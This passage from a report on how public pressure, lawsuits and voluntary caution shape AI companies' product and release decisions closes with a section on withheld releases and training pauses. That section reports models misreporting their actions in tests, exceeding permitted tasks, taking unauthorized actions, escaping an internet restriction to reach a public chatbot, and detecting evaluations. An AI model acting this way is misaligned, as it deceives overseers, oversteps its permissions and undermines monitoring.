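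A narrower complaint had a clearer effect. Fortune (2025) reported that in mid-October OpenAI stopped users from recreating Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter, Bernice King, objected to demeaning videos. OpenAI announced the pause jointly with King's estate and had given no sign at launch that it planned one.

None of these changes lasted long, because OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who cited focus and growing demand for computing power. App access was to end on 26 April and API access on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The Disney deal collapsed too. Although rights holders had objected to Sora and OpenAI announced its closure within six months, the company probably made that decision for business reasons rather than because of their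 objections.

### Character.AI and users under 18

The case of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, shows how lawsuits over deaths can affect an AI company, though it is not a frontier developer. In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with one of its chatbots, sued the company. The same day, Character.AI introduced measures to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Such measures take more than a day to design, so the company must have been preparing them already, either because it expected the lawsuit or for other reasons.

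A year later Character.AI went much further, giving up far more than OpenAI did over Sora. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 could no longer have open-ended chats with its characters from 25 November, and it limited them to two hours a day until then. SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025) reported that about 10% of the company's 20 million users were minors, who stood to lose its main feature.

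The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators. Futurism noticed that the company's announcement never mentioned the lawsuits. The omission is weak evidence that the suits didn't matter, since a defendant has good reason to leave out anything the families' lawyers could quote in court.

The ban had many other possible causes. Reporters had found chatbots on the platform that imitated dead children, and one modeled on Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a journalist who claimed to be a child. California had passed a law on companion chatbots that month. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating seven companies' chatbots. Two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors on 28 October, the day before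 the announcement. That was probably too late to have prompted the plan, though the company may have known the proposal was coming.

Comparing Character.AI with its rivals helps a little to show which pressures mattered. OpenAI was among the seven companies under investigation, and California's law was not aimed at a single firm, yet Character.AI said it was going further than its peers. Meta, for example, was letting parents block such chats but did not ban them. Pressure on all these companies can't by itself explain why one went further. Character.AI stood out because companionship was its main product and it faced several lawsuits over harm to children. Litigation therefore looks like an important cause, even though no court had ordered the company to act. A small company may also have been less able than Meta to afford years in court.

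The limit stayed in place, and Australia's regulator eSafety describes it in its advice for parents. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits from several families (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company said in its court filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (summarized in Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

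### The erotic mode that OpenAI shelved

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to verified adults from December. OpenAI postponed the feature to early 2026, then shelved it indefinitely in March. This looks like a success for the campaigners and commentators who had objected to it. But the Financial Times' reporting, which The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) retells, contains a surplus of explanations:

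- Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, and engineers found these hard to filter out.
- OpenAI's method of guessing users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time, so many minors could have got in.
- Its own advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some employees thought the feature didn't fit the company's mission.
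- Some investors saw little profit in it and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation.

*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) noted that OpenAI was also dropping side projects that week, including Sora. If the technical faults and doubtful profits would have stopped the launch anyway, public criticism made no difference to the outcome, and its M is 0. When several causes are each sufficient, M is 0 for each one taken separately, because the others would still produce the same outcome without it. One would have to ask instead what OpenAI would have done if nobody had objected or sued.

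Outside pressure may have contributed less directly. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it told investors that week that these were among the main risks to its business. The investors' worries may also have come partly from what happened to xAI in January, a link drawn in TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. If so, the outcry over Grok changed OpenAI's product as well as xAI's, and the two cases aren't independent evidence. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* suggested that dropping the feature might help OpenAI avoid more bad press as it competed for investors. In that case, OpenAI made the decision partly because it expected criticism, rather than in response to a particular critic.

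### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report

Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. When journalists asked about the missing card on 2 April, Google DeepMind answered that it was "forthcoming", according to Fortune (2025). Google published the card on 16 April, the day it launched the nearly identical preview version. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, records that the card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a mention of unnamed "third party external testers".

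Journalists may have led Google to publish the card a few days earlier. But Google had already promised the card and, because it treated the model's first version as an experiment, could easily have planned to publish the card with the second. The critics are more likely to have influenced the added line about testers, which addressed one of the gaps they had pointed out.

On 29 August, four months later, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments that Google had signed at an international summit in 2024 (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI organized their letter, and the signers included the former defence secretary Des Browne, TIME reported. They asked Google to clarify how it understood its commitments. Google could answer that it had promised to report on its models but not to do so on launch day,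 though the lawmakers could reply that a safety report is of little use when people have already been using the model for three weeks.

Google did not withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did much of what the critics had wanted when it launched its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025. It published the model card the same day, said that the UK's AI Security Institute had received early access, and named outside firms that had assessed the model. The letter may have helped, but Google had already published a launch-day card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August, four weeks before the lawmakers wrote. The EU's documentation duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and Google had agreed to sign the accompanying code of practice, so the law explains the change at least as well as the letter does.

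### Calls to pause or stop

Campaigners who wanted developers to stop building more powerful models had much less success. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI developers in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Musk. No major developer announced a pause. Musk founded xAI that year, and the company released the first Grok in November.

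The signers wanted a pause in training rather than in releases, though a long enough pause would have delayed releases too. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. If the signers had asked only for a six-month delay to GPT-5, OpenAI would have appeared to comply by following its existing plans.

Protesters have made more specific demands. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other developers agreed to do the same. The demand was modest in one sense, because DeepMind would have had to act only if its rivals did. Hassabis made no such statement in response. Anthropic released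 Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the end of September, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed within days, and again no frontier developer stopped. The statement was aimed at governments as much as at companies, so the companies' inaction is only a partial measure of its effect.

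These failures limit M more tightly than successes would, because M is p1 − p2 and so can't exceed p1. If companies always refuse a demand, its M is at most 0. But three refusals don't prove that p1 is 0. If such campaigns succeeded half the time, three in a row would still fail in one case out of eight. The better reason to expect a low p1 is that a developer that stops alone loses customers and researchers to rivals that carry on. Trazzi's conditional demand was designed to get around this problem.

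### The failures that nobody remembers

Journalists write about campaigns that produce a visible result, so a list of famous cases makes pressure look more effective than it is. For example, AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblower cases and published 22. Six of those 22 had a named whistleblower, and the company changed something in all six. The success rate across all the cases reviewed would be below 9% if none of the others led to a change, and 100% if they all did. AIWI may not have chosen its cases by outcome, but insiders whose warnings led nowhere are less likely to appear in the public sources it used. The changes it counts also vary greatly. Google ended a censored search engine for China after Jack Poulson resigned in protest. After Shane Jones complained about violent and sexualized pictures from Microsoft's image generator, the company updated some safety features but kept the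 product on the market.

A fairer list has to include demands that came to nothing:

| Demand | What the company did | Did critics get what they asked for? | What else could explain the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Grok sexualizing real people (January 2026) | Partial limits within two weeks | Partly | National laws |
| Act on workers' reports about Grok (September 2025) | Nothing visible | No | Few people could see the images |
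| Remove X and Grok from app stores | Apple and Google appear to have kept both | No | X's own limits came the same day |
| Ask permission to use characters in Sora 2 | Promised new controls after three days | Largely, until Sora closed | OpenAI wanted licensing deals |
| Protect minors on Character.AI | Ended open-ended chats a year after the first death lawsuit | Largely | New laws on the way |
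| Drop ChatGPT's erotic mode | Shelved it after five months | Yes, as of March 2026 | Technical faults, little profit |
| Publish Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report | Published it two weeks after press questions | Partly | Google had already promised it |
| Pause training for six months (2023) | Nothing | No | Rivals would have carried on |
| Promise to stop if others do (2025) | Nothing | No | Rivals unlikely to agree |
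| Stop work on superintelligence (2025) | Nothing | No | Aimed largely at governments |

Critics got at least part of what they wanted in five of these ten cases. That proportion means little, because including more protests would lower it and including more withdrawn features would raise it. The table also omits private complaints, which might include some of the most effective ones. For example, an app store that privately threatened to remove Grok would have had far more power over xAI than 28 groups signing an open letter.

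Every successful demand in the table concerned a feature, a group of users or a document. None of the demands to stop building or releasing frontier models succeeded.

### Features now or laws later

One reading of this pattern is that public pressure can remove a feature or speed up paperwork but can't stop a flagship model. This is plausible because OpenAI could drop an erotic mode that investors expected to earn little, whereas holding back its main model would threaten the whole business. In Barry's terms, campaigners can overcome weak opposition but not strong opposition. The return of GPT-4o and the contract revision during the ChatGPT boycott also fit this reading, since OpenAI gave up little in either case.

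On the other reading, public pressure works mainly through legislators, so counting companies' concessions misses most of its effect. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argued, without testing the claim, that cars, television and the internet all followed the same historical pattern, in which harms accumulated, the public grew alarmed and governments made rules. Events in 2026 provide some support. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the beginning of December, eleven months after the Grok scandal, and it applies to every company that offers such a tool.

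Pressure can also reach developers through their business partners. The toymaker Mattel delayed its AI toys with OpenAI after months of criticism from parents and campaigners. According to Newser's *Public Shaming Is Our Best Defense Against Big Tech* (2026), the columnist Jessica Grose cited this case to argue that shaming toy companies, advertisers and app stores works better than shaming technology giants directly, and might push lawmakers to act.

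Influence through legislation is easy to overstate, however. AIWI credits the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen with directly shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, the law that Ofcom later used to investigate X. If that is right, her 2021 disclosures helped change an AI product in 2026, an effect that a count of Facebook's concessions would miss. But the European Commission proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government published a draft of its own in May 2021, months before Haugen went public. She may have strengthened both laws without being necessary for either. Similarly, governments held their first AI safety summit a little over seven months after the pause letter appeared, but ChatGPT's success might have led to a summit anyway.

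A law also works only if it changes what companies do. The Commission's case against X over Grok was still open in December 2026, and Ofcom had not reached a decision by October. Vergnolle doubts that the new EU ban will achieve more than vigorously enforcing the existing rules would have, and notes that the US administration is pressing Europe to enforce them less. Even if websites and apps comply, the activity may move elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) cites research on the rise of a dedicated deepfake site after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

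If companies respond mainly to embarrassment, they should impose limits worldwide within days and loosen some of them once reporters lose interest. If they respond mainly to law, their limits should differ by country, become stricter as a bill nears passage and stay in place after the coverage stops. Researchers could test this by running the same prompts on Grok every month from countries with and without a ban. They could also compare drafts of bills from before and after a scandal to see whether legislators changed the text in response, using countries with similar politics but different amounts of coverage as a rough control group.

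Internal launch calendars would be the decisive evidence for flagship models. If a launch date moved after a hunger strike or an open letter, the first reading would be wrong. If dates moved when a legislature took up a bill, even in a month without protests or headlines, the second would be much better supported. The EU's new ban allows an easier test with an ordinary product. If Grok no longer undresses people in images for users in Paris but still does so for users in a country without such a law, the ban has stopped a practice that eleven months of bad publicity did not.

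## Campaigns and boycotts in other industries

The public record on frontier AI contains a few dozen demands at most. Researchers who study older industries have compiled records of hundreds of boycotts, protests and shareholder resolutions, including many that failed. That is enough to estimate how often companies give in and to compare successful demands with failed ones. Their results are useful here only if AI developers weigh demands roughly as restaurants and chemical companies do.

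### How often boycotted companies give in

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined corporate boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of press coverage, especially if their reputations had already fallen. King had expected falling sales to matter too, but they made no statistically significant difference, according to a summary by his business school at Northwestern University quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

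Most companies in the study refused to concede, but accounts differ on how many conceded. NewsOne's summary gives 53 of 144, or 37%, while the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of the researcher, *Brayden King*, gives 25%. The lower figure may leave out partial concessions.

These percentages estimate p1, the chance that a company acts under pressure. Since M can't exceed p1, the boycotts raised the chance of a concession by at most 0.25 or 0.37 on average, and by less if some companies would have changed course anyway. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) reports that Toyota pulled a television advertisement in 2001 shortly after Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition began a boycott over it. Toyota would have stopped showing the advertisement eventually, but it also announced plans to raise its spending on minority-owned businesses by 35%, which it probably wouldn't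 have done without the boycott.

The 2008 results compare boycotted companies only with one another, so they show which boycotts did better but not what the companies would have done without a boycott. Serious misconduct may also explain part of the apparent effect of press coverage, because it attracts more reporters and gives a company more reason to stop even if nobody organizes a boycott.

The sample includes only boycotts that reached a national newspaper, which probably makes the success rate too high. If three unreported boycotts failed for every reported one, a rate of 25% would fall to about 6%. On the other hand, activists don't seem to have targeted companies because those companies were likely to yield. Scholars Strategy Network notes that well-regarded companies are more likely to become targets, and in the 2008 study companies with strong reputations tended not to yield.

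### What a boycott costs a company

King's 2011 study has a clearer counterfactual, but for share prices instead of concessions. It covers 133 boycotts of 189 targets, of which King could use 177. For each company, King took the 239 days before the boycott and estimated how its share price usually moved with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual daily gain when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, added up over the day of the announcement and the day after. Suppose α is 0 and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% in a day, the share should rise by 1.2%. If the share rises by only 0.7%, the abnormal return for that day is −0.5%. King left out cases where other important news about the company, such as an earnings report, came out in the same two days.

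*Boycotts and the bottom line* (Kellogg School of Management, 2011) reports that share prices fell by an average of half a percent after a boycott was announced, and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage. For a company worth $100 billion, the first fall alone is $500 million, far more than it costs to pull an advertisement. But the fall reflects the losses investors expect, and they may be wrong. King said in *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research) that the typical boycott has little effect on sales. King also suggested in 2017 that the growing number of boycotts might dilute their effect and that companies might do better to wait them out. Companies may therefore concede less often today than the rates from 1990 to 2005 suggest.

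Some companies respond to a boycott with publicity instead of a concession. A Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television shows with sex and violence. After two months, the company paid for newspaper advertisements defending its support of "traditional American values on television". Research by Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King, summarized by Scholars Strategy Network, found that boycotted companies put out more claims about their good works. The researchers compared them with similar companies that had not been boycotted, to account for any general rise in such claims. AI developers may do the same, so a new safety pledge after a scandal is weak evidence that a launch plan has changed.

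### Demands from environmental groups

*Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action* (Eesley and Lenox, 2006) examines more than 600 actions against American companies over environmental issues from 1971 to 2003. Secondary stakeholders, such as campaigners, have no contract with the company, unlike its staff or suppliers. Earlier researchers had proposed that managers pay attention to groups they see as powerful, legitimate and urgent. Eesley and Lenox studied actions instead of managers' perceptions, and argued that these qualities depend on the combination of group, request and company. For example, a group with enough power to get a factory to filter its waste water might not have enough to get it to close. Dahl similarly insisted that a claim about power must name its scope.

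Companies have responded better to groups with more money and to requests on issues the public considers legitimate, according to Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?*. They have also been more likely to agree when a group made demands of several companies at once. This is encouraging for campaigners who want AI developers to slow down together, because a developer loses fewer customers by waiting if its rivals wait too. But companies may have agreed more often in these cases because groups send their easier requests to more companies.

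These comparisons have the same gap as King's because they include only companies that faced a demand. They can show that a rich group does better than a poor one, but not how many companies would have cleaned up without pressure from either. The effect of legitimacy is especially hard to interpret, since a company may already have been planning to meet a request that most of the public supports.

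Activists' success rate will also look too high if they pick companies that were likely to yield. *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) addresses this problem by modeling both how activists choose companies and how companies respond. It tests the model on American environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003.

Campaigners have left some companies alone because a campaign would have cost too much or threatened the company too little. According to *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism*, activists put pressure on the suppliers and distributors of such companies instead. Frontier developers may well be such companies, in which case success rates from ordinary campaigns would overstate how often campaigns succeed in AI. AI developers' business partners have already faced such pressure, including demands that app stores remove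 Grok and criticism of Mattel's AI toys.

### Shareholder resolutions and threatened laws

A shareholder resolution is a proposal that a company's owners vote on, usually at the annual meeting. In *Responding to Public and Private Politics*, Reid and Toffel (2009) found that a company was more likely to disclose its climate strategy if shareholders had filed resolutions against it or others in its industry. Threats of state regulation had a similar effect, even when the rules were aimed at other industries. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, Dow Chemical, Exxon Mobil and Monsanto all received environmental resolutions between 2004 and 2006. All three then shared data with the Carbon Disclosure Project, a London organization that publishes companies' climate data, between 2006 and 2007.

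Using companies under less pressure to estimate what would have happened without the pressure is better than studying boycotted companies alone. However, pressure on one company can also affect others, which complicates the comparison. Suppose a resolution raises the chance of disclosure from 0.3 to 0.6 at the company that receives it, and from 0.3 to 0.4 at a worried competitor. Comparing the two companies would give an effect of 0.2, although the true effect on the first is 0.3. Selection could bias the estimate upwards if shareholders filed resolutions mainly where managers were already close to disclosing.

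Disclosure is also a small demand to make of a company. Compliance Week reported that in 2008 the investment firm Calvert Group filed resolutions on climate disclosure at ten companies, and that six agreed to produce reports to avoid a fight over the vote. That 60% success rate is well above the rate for boycotts, but ten companies chosen by one investor are a small and unrepresentative sample.

Investors sometimes get more expensive changes. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) examines what companies do after investors press them over the environment. An earlier version of the paper compared changes at these companies with changes at others over the same period. The targeted companies cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions, and they did not do so by producing less. The extra spending on equipment hurt their financial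 performance. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be paying for better safeguards without delaying the launch.

Other evidence on shareholders is less encouraging for campaigners. After the US Securities and Exchange Commission amended its rules on shareholder proposals, companies exposed to the change adopted much the same climate strategies as companies that weren't. The only clear difference was that the exposed companies announced more net-zero goals, and declaring a goal is easier than following a detailed timetable.

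These comparisons may miss slow effects. McDonnell, King and Sarah Soule followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009, recording boycotts, activist shareholders' proposals on social issues and each company's response to those proposals. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* reports that activism often works through small reforms, such as a board committee on social responsibility that later makes a company more open to demands. In one of its examples, McDonald's shareholders voted down a resolution against foam cups in 2011, but the resolution won enough votes to get the company's attention, and McDonald's switched to paper cups in its American restaurants within two years. McDonald's may have had other reasons to switch by then. Still, a campaign that fails to delay one AI model could lead to a review committee that delays a later one, and a count of immediate concessions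 would miss that effect.

### Promises about hens

Animal-welfare groups have persuaded food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. How often companies keep these promises is more relevant to release decisions than how often they make them, because an AI developer can easily promise caution months before a launch and drop the promise when a competitor gets ahead.

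Even when a company keeps its promise, it might have made the same change without the campaign. California has banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, for example, so a company would have had to change its supplies there anyway. A fair test would compare companies that made a promise under pressure with similar companies that campaigners had not yet approached. That comparison would still be imperfect, because some companies change early to avoid becoming the next target, and campaigners may start with companies that use few eggs and can agree at little cost.

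The wording of a promise also affects how much it binds a company. Food companies readily say they are committed to animal welfare, which obliges them to do almost nothing. They are more reluctant to commit to a named certifier's standard, because outsiders can check whether they meet it and may hold them liable if they don't. An AI developer could likewise promise to release models responsibly without changing any release date. A promise not to launch until a named evaluator has published its results would be much harder to reinterpret, but it requires agreement on which tests to run and who should run them.

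### Whether such campaigns could delay a frontier model

The egg campaigns suggest that a company gives in when it expects the campaign to cost it more than the concession would. Cage-free eggs raise the price of one ingredient by perhaps 10 or 20%, and a company can start buying them within weeks or months. It knows roughly what the change will cost, and a moderate-sized campaign can cost it more.

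If a campaign would cost an AI developer $50 million in lost subscriptions and staff time, the developer should be willing to drop a feature that earns $20 million to end the campaign. But it should refuse to delay a new flagship model by 30 days if the model would bring in $10 million a day, because the delay would cost $300 million even before any customers left for a rival. The public cases in AI fit this reasoning, since campaigners won changes to features but no pause in training.

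Skeptics think the gap is even larger than this example suggests, because a developer can't put a limit on what it might lose by falling behind. Google had over 90% of the web search market and still treated the arrival of rival chatbots as an emergency. If AI is as valuable as the developers believe, a campaign would have to threaten enormous losses to make one of them fall behind on purpose. The fossil fuel industry kept selling oil through decades of bad publicity because the profits were larger than the damage from that publicity.

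Supporters of corporate campaigns answer that competition also makes developers easier to hurt. If losing a few months would hurt a developer so much, so would a campaign that distracts managers, drives away researchers or brings regulation closer. Campaigners could also target companies with more to lose in other businesses. Some anti-abortion campaigns suggest that boycotting everything a company sells may work better than boycotting one kind of product across all companies. By this reasoning, Microsoft or Google might give in over a chatbot to protect its other business, whereas OpenAI depends too heavily on its models to do the same.

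The supporters are right that when stakes are high, a company can lose more from a campaign as well as from conceding to it. But if the demand is to delay a flagship model, the loss from conceding grows almost automatically, because every day of waiting gives rivals an advantage. The loss from the campaign grows only if campaigners can disrupt the company, and none of the boycott statistics show that they can do so on this scale. Demands for better safeguards, outside tests or the removal of a feature have much better odds, and the results on environmental investors suggest that companies will sometimes spend substantial sums to meet them.

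Boycotts are also harder to time against a model launch. A food company can change the eggs it buys at any point in a campaign that lasts for years, but a model launches only once. A boycott that began when the public first heard of a model would have cost its developer little money by launch day. To affect a launch date, campaigners would probably have to win a rule in advance, such as a fixed period of outside testing before every release.

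## Releases that developers held back without a public demand

Studies of boycotts mostly measure how often companies give in under pressure. To find out how much a government request changes developers' release decisions, we also need to know how often they hold back a model when nobody asks them to.

Four times between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic withheld models with no record of a government, customer or campaigner asking them to. Someone may have asked privately, and if so, these cases make the developers look more cautious than they are.

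### GPT-2

In 2018, OpenAI developed GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and reconstructs how the company decided to release the model in stages. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said staff tried the model and wondered whether they had built "deep fakes for text". They grew more worried as training continued and the model improved. Around the end of the year, Cameron used it to write fake news about Brexit and sent the results to colleagues, which alarmed more of them.

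OpenAI was already looking for a chance to publish less before it withheld GPT-2. Some of its staff had helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which discussed whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing their findings. In its charter, from the same year, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly "a symbolic thing". OpenAI wanted researchers to get used to withholding models before models became more dangerous.

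OpenAI timed the release of GPT-2 partly in response to Google. In January 2019, Google researchers wrote that a related system might one day generate realistic long articles. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the usual way, and wanted to shape the discussion first. On 14 February, OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion.

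Cameron also remembered people advising against a release before the American midterm elections in November 2018, but they apparently made no threats. Most outside pressure was to release the model. AI researchers expect one another to share their models, and many accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger or seeking publicity. OpenAI therefore seems to have held back GPT-2 by its own choice. The case is a poor guide to 2026, however, because OpenAI was then a research lab with no mass-market product and few customers to lose by waiting.

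### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much more to lose when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not offer the model to the public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* quotes the company's reason, that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organizations got access so they could search their own software. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

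Anthropic briefed the American and British governments on Mythos, but there is no record that either asked the company to withhold it. Within days, American agencies were reportedly trying to get access. The White House's plan to review new models was a response to Mythos, so it can't have caused Anthropic to restrict the model.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations after several weeks of work with the US government, its existing partners and others. Officials may well have influenced who joined or how soon, but the model had already been closed to the public for eight weeks.

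Amodei estimated that waiting until June "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending Anthropic's record against a critic at the advocacy group Encode AI, so he had a reason to emphasize the loss. A limited launch also has commercial advantages that would offset some of the loss. For example, it attracts publicity, and a company short of computing power can serve 50 partners more easily than millions of users.

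### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026)).

According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model did not accurately report what it had done in some tests. It also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking with the user. These faults were related to an improvement by OpenAI that made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks. A model that keeps trying may also continue when it should stop and ask.

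This case resembles a request-driven delay more closely than the others do, because a finished model missed its planned launch month. It is still limited evidence about flagship launches. GPT-6.1 was an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released and could keep selling. Delaying the first GPT-6 model would presumably have cost the company far more.

The faults would also have bothered paying customers. A business that asks an AI agent to update its accounts doesn't want the agent to change other files or misreport what it changed. OpenAI might have delayed a model like this even if it cared only about sales.

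### Anthropic's halt on general releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently pushed back some launches and paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Amodei added that Anthropic had also delayed its own employees' full use of one frontier model.

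The announcement doesn't identify the postponed launches or their original dates. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. The pause may have begun after those updates. In early December, it was still too recent for outsiders to know whether it would delay public access by a week or several months.

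### Pauses in training

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so this model doesn't exist yet. Johnson's headline and opening treat the delay as a delay to a model's release, but Amodei announced the release pause separately. That pause affects models that Anthropic has already trained, and it lasts until the filters improve.

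OpenAI and Anthropic paused training or testing several times in 2026:

| Pause | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its biggest training run | A model's skill at hacking |
| Anthropic, disclosed on 1 September | Some training and cybersecurity tests | Unauthorized actions by its models |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model reached the internet |
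| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment |

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's first pause lasted several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company stopped outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly stopped its own.

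OpenAI's September pause was separate from the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, though news of both came out within a few days. The pause followed an incident in which a different model, which OpenAI was training without internet access, got around this restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

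A pause in training may have little effect on what a company can eventually build. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled Anthropic's six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start the training run with better methods than it would have had in November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thought the model slightly underestimated the delay's effect.

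Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Lifland estimated that continuing this shorter wait as AI progress accelerates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. It has more effect than the one-time pretraining delay because it applies to every new model.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks could be substantial for Anthropic's position against its rivals even if Lifland is right about dangerous capabilities. Neither estimate concerns a launch date, and a company may make up the lost time before launch, so training pauses shouldn't count as releases held back when estimating p2.

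### How voluntary the decisions were

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral". No law required them and no rival had to do the same. But a company can also act without an order because it expects one, and by the autumn of 2026 every developer had seen the government shut off two of Anthropic's models in June. There are three plausible reasons for the delays, and they lead one to expect different things:

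| Reason | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Internal safety standards | Delays follow bad test results and end when the results improve, whatever officials or rivals do |
| Fear of a government reaction | Delays become more common after the June order and concern risks that worry officials |
| Commercial motives | Delays affect minor upgrades, faulty products or models that the company can't yet serve to everyone |

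Mythos Preview is the best recent evidence that internal standards affect release decisions, because Anthropic withheld it two months before the June order. Anthropic also kept the model's successors restricted after the government lifted its controls. Access to Mythos 5.1 remained limited to a small set of vetted organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

However, Anthropic's and OpenAI's written standards are looser than these decisions suggest. The Next Web reported that in February 2026, around the time Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, it loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy to commit only to matching competitors' safety efforts. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

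OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra after safety testers told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). The model detected that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behavior in tests might not continue in ordinary use. If OpenAI applied the same standard to both models, that standard evidently allowed this much uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra but not the faults observed in GPT-6.1.

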